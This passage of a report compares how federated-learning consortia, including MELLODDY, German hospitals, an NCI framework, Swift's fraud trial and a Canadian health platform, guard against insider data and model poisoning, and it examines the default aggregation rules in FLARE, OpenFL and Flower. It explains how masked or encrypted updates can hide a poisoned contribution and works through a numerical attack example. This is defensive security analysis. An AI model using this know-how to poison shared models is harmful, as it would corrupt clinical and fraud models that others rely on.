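The finished model is public, so anyone can check it for a backdoor, but if it contains one, people outside the consortium may also build on it. Tölle and colleagues plan to reuse the network for further research, and more hospitals are joining. Their work is a research study, and doctors do not yet use the model to treat patients.

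### The framework from the NCI prototype

In 2023, the NCI offered cancer centres extra funding to build proof-of-concept networks for federated learning. Bottomly and colleagues drew on the first year of this work to write a framework for managing risk in academic medical centres. The framework recommends controls but doesn't show which ones the networks' members used.

Bottomly and colleagues call an individual bad actor inside a medical centre "a low-probability scenario", but they are more worried about insiders than this phrase suggests, because they consider partner organisations the likelier concern.

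They also name data poisoning, model poisoning and Byzantine attacks as risks from a compromised participant, and explain that security depends partly on the aggregation method. Their threat model is therefore broader than MELLODDY's or the German hospitals'. The controls they recommend depend on how sensitive the data are and how much harm the model could do.

| Data risk | Model risk | What reviewers examine | Security controls |
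|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, memorisation of records, robustness to attack | Vetted administrators, limited access rights, and encryption of updates, added noise or both |
| High | Low | Memorisation and robustness to attack | Vetted administrators and limited access rights |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, robustness to attack | Limited access rights, with extra scrutiny of lead researchers and site administrators |
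| Low | Low | A quick review | Limited access rights |

A simple research model trained on anonymised clinical records would get the quick review. A language model that helps doctors make decisions, trained on health records and genetic data, would need everything in the first row.

Bottomly and colleagues suggest assessing robustness by having a team attack the training process in NVIDIA FLARE's simulator before real training begins. Reviewers would repeat the assessment on the finished model. This is the most direct precaution against poisoning in any of these projects. The tests can show that a planned method is fragile, but an insider may later use an attack that the team didn't try.

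The strictest controls also make it harder to inspect members' updates. High-risk projects can have each site add noise to its updates before sending them, or use homomorphic encryption, which lets the server combine encrypted updates without reading them. Homomorphic encryption protects members from a spying coordinator but, like masking, also hides a poisoned update. In NVIDIA benchmarks that Bottomly and colleagues cite, it increased training time by 20 per cent and made messages 15 times as large.

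Vetting staff is also largely about keeping data safe. The US Justice Department restricts access to sensitive data, including human genetic data, by people who live in certain countries, such as China, or work for organisations there. Bottomly and colleagues cite this restriction to argue for a formal review of everyone who receives a role in the network. Their example of a malicious or careless lead researcher is someone who trains a large model that memorises patients' data. The same review might also identify people likely to sabotage a model, but they don't discuss that use.

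One proposal is for a consortium to centralise its AI governance and let the member with the most experience lead the evaluation. This would help hospitals without their own specialists. It would also give the lead member considerable control over the tests, so its partners would need someone else to evaluate that member's contributions.

### Swift's trial and Canada's platform

In September, Swift (2025) announced the results of a trial with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. They trained a model on ten million artificial transactions to find suspicious cross-border payments. The model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. The announcement doesn't give the detection rates, so the improvement could be from 5 to 10 per cent or from 45 to 90.

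Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) described the planned design nine months earlier in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*. Swift would manage the central server and supply a trained model as the starting point. The server would run in a trusted execution environment. A secure aggregation protocol would compute weighted averages, partly to prevent the server from linking contributions to individual banks.

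If the banks masked their updates, even the program in the protected hardware could recover only the total. This would protect each bank's business secrets, but it would also make it harder to identify a bank that sent false fraud labels.

Swift's announcements and the earlier plan don't mention poisoning or explain how the project vetted participants or reviewed code. Swift published the full results in a separate eBook, *Fighting fraud through data collaboration*, so these omissions don't show that the project ignored these matters. The trial took place in a test environment with no real transactions at stake, so a bribed analyst would have had little reason to interfere. Swift planned to invite more institutions and then use real transactions in a second phase, in which false labels could help real criminals.

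Canada's platform is at an earlier stage. The Digital Health & Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, published in October 2026, describes a central hub that connects computers inside hospitals. The hub receives only summary information, such as the names of tables and the number of records. A researcher in Vancouver could use it to learn that hospitals in Montreal and Toronto hold relevant breast cancer data, but would need each hospital's approval before sending a model there to train.

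The hub checks users' identities and access rights. The hospital computers connect only to approved data sources and scan them for names, health numbers and dates of birth. These are mainly privacy controls, but allowing only approved sources could also prevent a researcher from training on a made-up table. It wouldn't help if a staff member changed records in an approved source. The project, led by the Terry Fox Research Institute, is still testing its privacy protections, so it can't yet show how well the design works in practice.

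### What the software does by default

Most consortia don't write their own aggregation code, so their software's default settings matter. NVIDIA FLARE's *nvflare.app_common.aggregators package* describes a weighted average as "often used as the default". Users can add their own rule, but the package doesn't include a median or a trimmed mean.

By default, this average gives more weight to sites that perform more training steps in a round. Only the site can observe how many steps it performed, so a false report would have the same effect as an inflated sample count. A consortium can also set a weight for each named member, but it must do this itself and should check how the weights interact with the step count.

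FLARE's ready-made recipe for federated averaging weights updates by the amount of local training data, according to NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.pt.recipes.fedavg*. Users can replace this rule with their own.

NVIDIA lists poisoning and backdoors among the main security concerns in federated learning, along with the detection of malicious or faulty updates. Its security overview then groups FLARE's protections into six areas, none of which is robust aggregation: identity and access, communication, data privacy, audit logs, checks for unsafe software components, and protected hardware.

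Two of these protections could still help against an insider. The audit logs record users' commands and the progress of each training job across sites, which could help investigators identify who started a suspicious run. They wouldn't show that a radiologist had changed a label in the hospital's own records system. Protected hardware could do more to prevent tampering. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a setup that limits each site to certified training code that the partners have approved. NVIDIA presents this mainly as a way to stop code from stealing data.

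FLARE recently improved the evidence of who sent an update. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes an option that lets sites keep their private keys to themselves. A hospital that uses it can no longer deny sending an update by claiming that the Project Admin had a copy of its key.

OpenFL, another open-source toolkit, includes a robust rule but doesn't use it by default. In May 2024, its *Override Aggregation Function* listed the weighted average as the default and the median among the predefined options. A consortium could therefore switch to the median without writing its own aggregation rule.

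The documentation for OpenFL 1.8 also includes "clipped" averaging as an example of how to write a custom rule. The code multiplies every member's change by the same ratio, although the name suggests a cap on the length of updates. Suppose four honest members each send +1 and an attacker sends −9. With a ratio of 0.5, the changes become +0.5 and −4.5 and average −0.5, so the attacker still reverses the direction of training, but more slowly. With a true cap of 1, the attacker's −9 would become −1, and the average would be +0.6.

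Chen and colleagues list Flower, a third toolkit, among three platforms that offer a robust rule such as Krum. This makes the rule easy to try, but doesn't show that any consortium has chosen it. The German hospitals used a different library, Fed-BioMed, because it supported many security features from the start. The features that Tölle and colleagues describe protect connections and control who can log in.

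### The projects compared

"Unknown" means the accounts cited above are inconclusive on that point. The third column describes the framework's recommendations because the prototype's own practice is mostly unpublished.

| | MELLODDY | German hospitals | Framework from the NCI prototype | Swift trial | Canadian platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 drug companies | 8 university hospitals | Academic medical centres | 13 financial institutions | Hospitals and research institutions |
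| Stage | Production, three yearly runs | Research on real scans | Advice based on a prototype | Trial with artificial data | In development |
| Purpose | Predict how molecules behave | Plan heart valve replacements | Medical AI in general | Detect payment fraud | Health research |
| Threat model | Honest-but-curious companies and coordinator | Honest members | Partner organisations, compromised sites, a few bad individuals | Unknown | Mainly privacy breaches and unauthorised access |
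| Admission and identity | A separate cloud account for each company | Passwords, encryption keys, listed addresses | Vetted administrators, limited access rights | Unknown | User login and approval by each hospital |
| Code control | Three companies review every change | Shared software; review unknown | Each site decides whether to accept outside code | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aggregation rule | Weighted by data points | Variant of federated averaging | No rule prescribed in the risk table | Weighted average planned | Unknown |
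| Privacy technology | Masked updates | None during training beyond keeping data local | Encryption or noise for the highest risk | Protected hardware and secure aggregation planned | Data stay local; scans for identifying details |
| Audit | Cirosec, then every company | Comparison of labels; security audit unknown | Tests before and after training | Unknown | Privacy tests under way |
| Poisoning | Considered and set aside | Acknowledged, then assumed away | Named as a risk and covered by attack tests | Not mentioned in the announcements | Unknown |

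### Safeguards against leaks and outsiders

Most of the controls in the table protect data from theft or keep strangers out. Passwords and listed addresses stop outsiders from connecting, and masks and encryption stop the coordinator from reading a member's update. MELLODDY's code reviews protected its members from one another, but only from harmful changes to the shared code. None of these controls checks whether a legitimate member has sent a poisoned update.

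Ellrott and colleagues observe the same bias in federated learning platforms, whose security measures are often meant to stop outside attacks. They recommend more demanding tests, including tests for poisoned models. Yet the "bad actor" question in their checklist is about whether someone could send in a model to extract identifiable data, rather than about poisoning. As a simple precaution, they suggest tracking the shared model's performance and checking any changes against which members' data went into the training. This works best if members join one at a time.

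No project in the table is known to use robust aggregation, in production or in a trial. The evidence is strongest for MELLODDY and the German hospitals, because both published the aggregation rule they used and neither rule is robust. MELLODDY also described its masks, weights and code reviews in detail, so it would probably have mentioned a filter if it had one. The evidence is weaker for Swift, because its partners planned to use a weighted average but the final design may have been different.

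The consortia's priorities were understandable. Trade secrets and patients' records needed protection from the start, whereas poisoning is a less certain danger. Filters can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks, and MELLODDY's members gained only a few per cent from working together.

Despite these reasons, a member could still poison the models. In MELLODDY, the German study and Swift's plan, partners largely trusted each other to supply accurate records and labels. The German study's label comparison is an exception. It found a real mistake, which suggests that similar checks would be useful elsewhere even if every member is honest.

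The five projects in the table also can't represent every consortium. One of the largest medical studies, by the FeTS initiative, trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans from 6,314 patients. Another, EXAM, predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The Cancer AI Alliance links American cancer centres, and drug companies in the AI Structural Biology consortium jointly train models of protein structure. Any of these may have stronger protections against a dishonest member.
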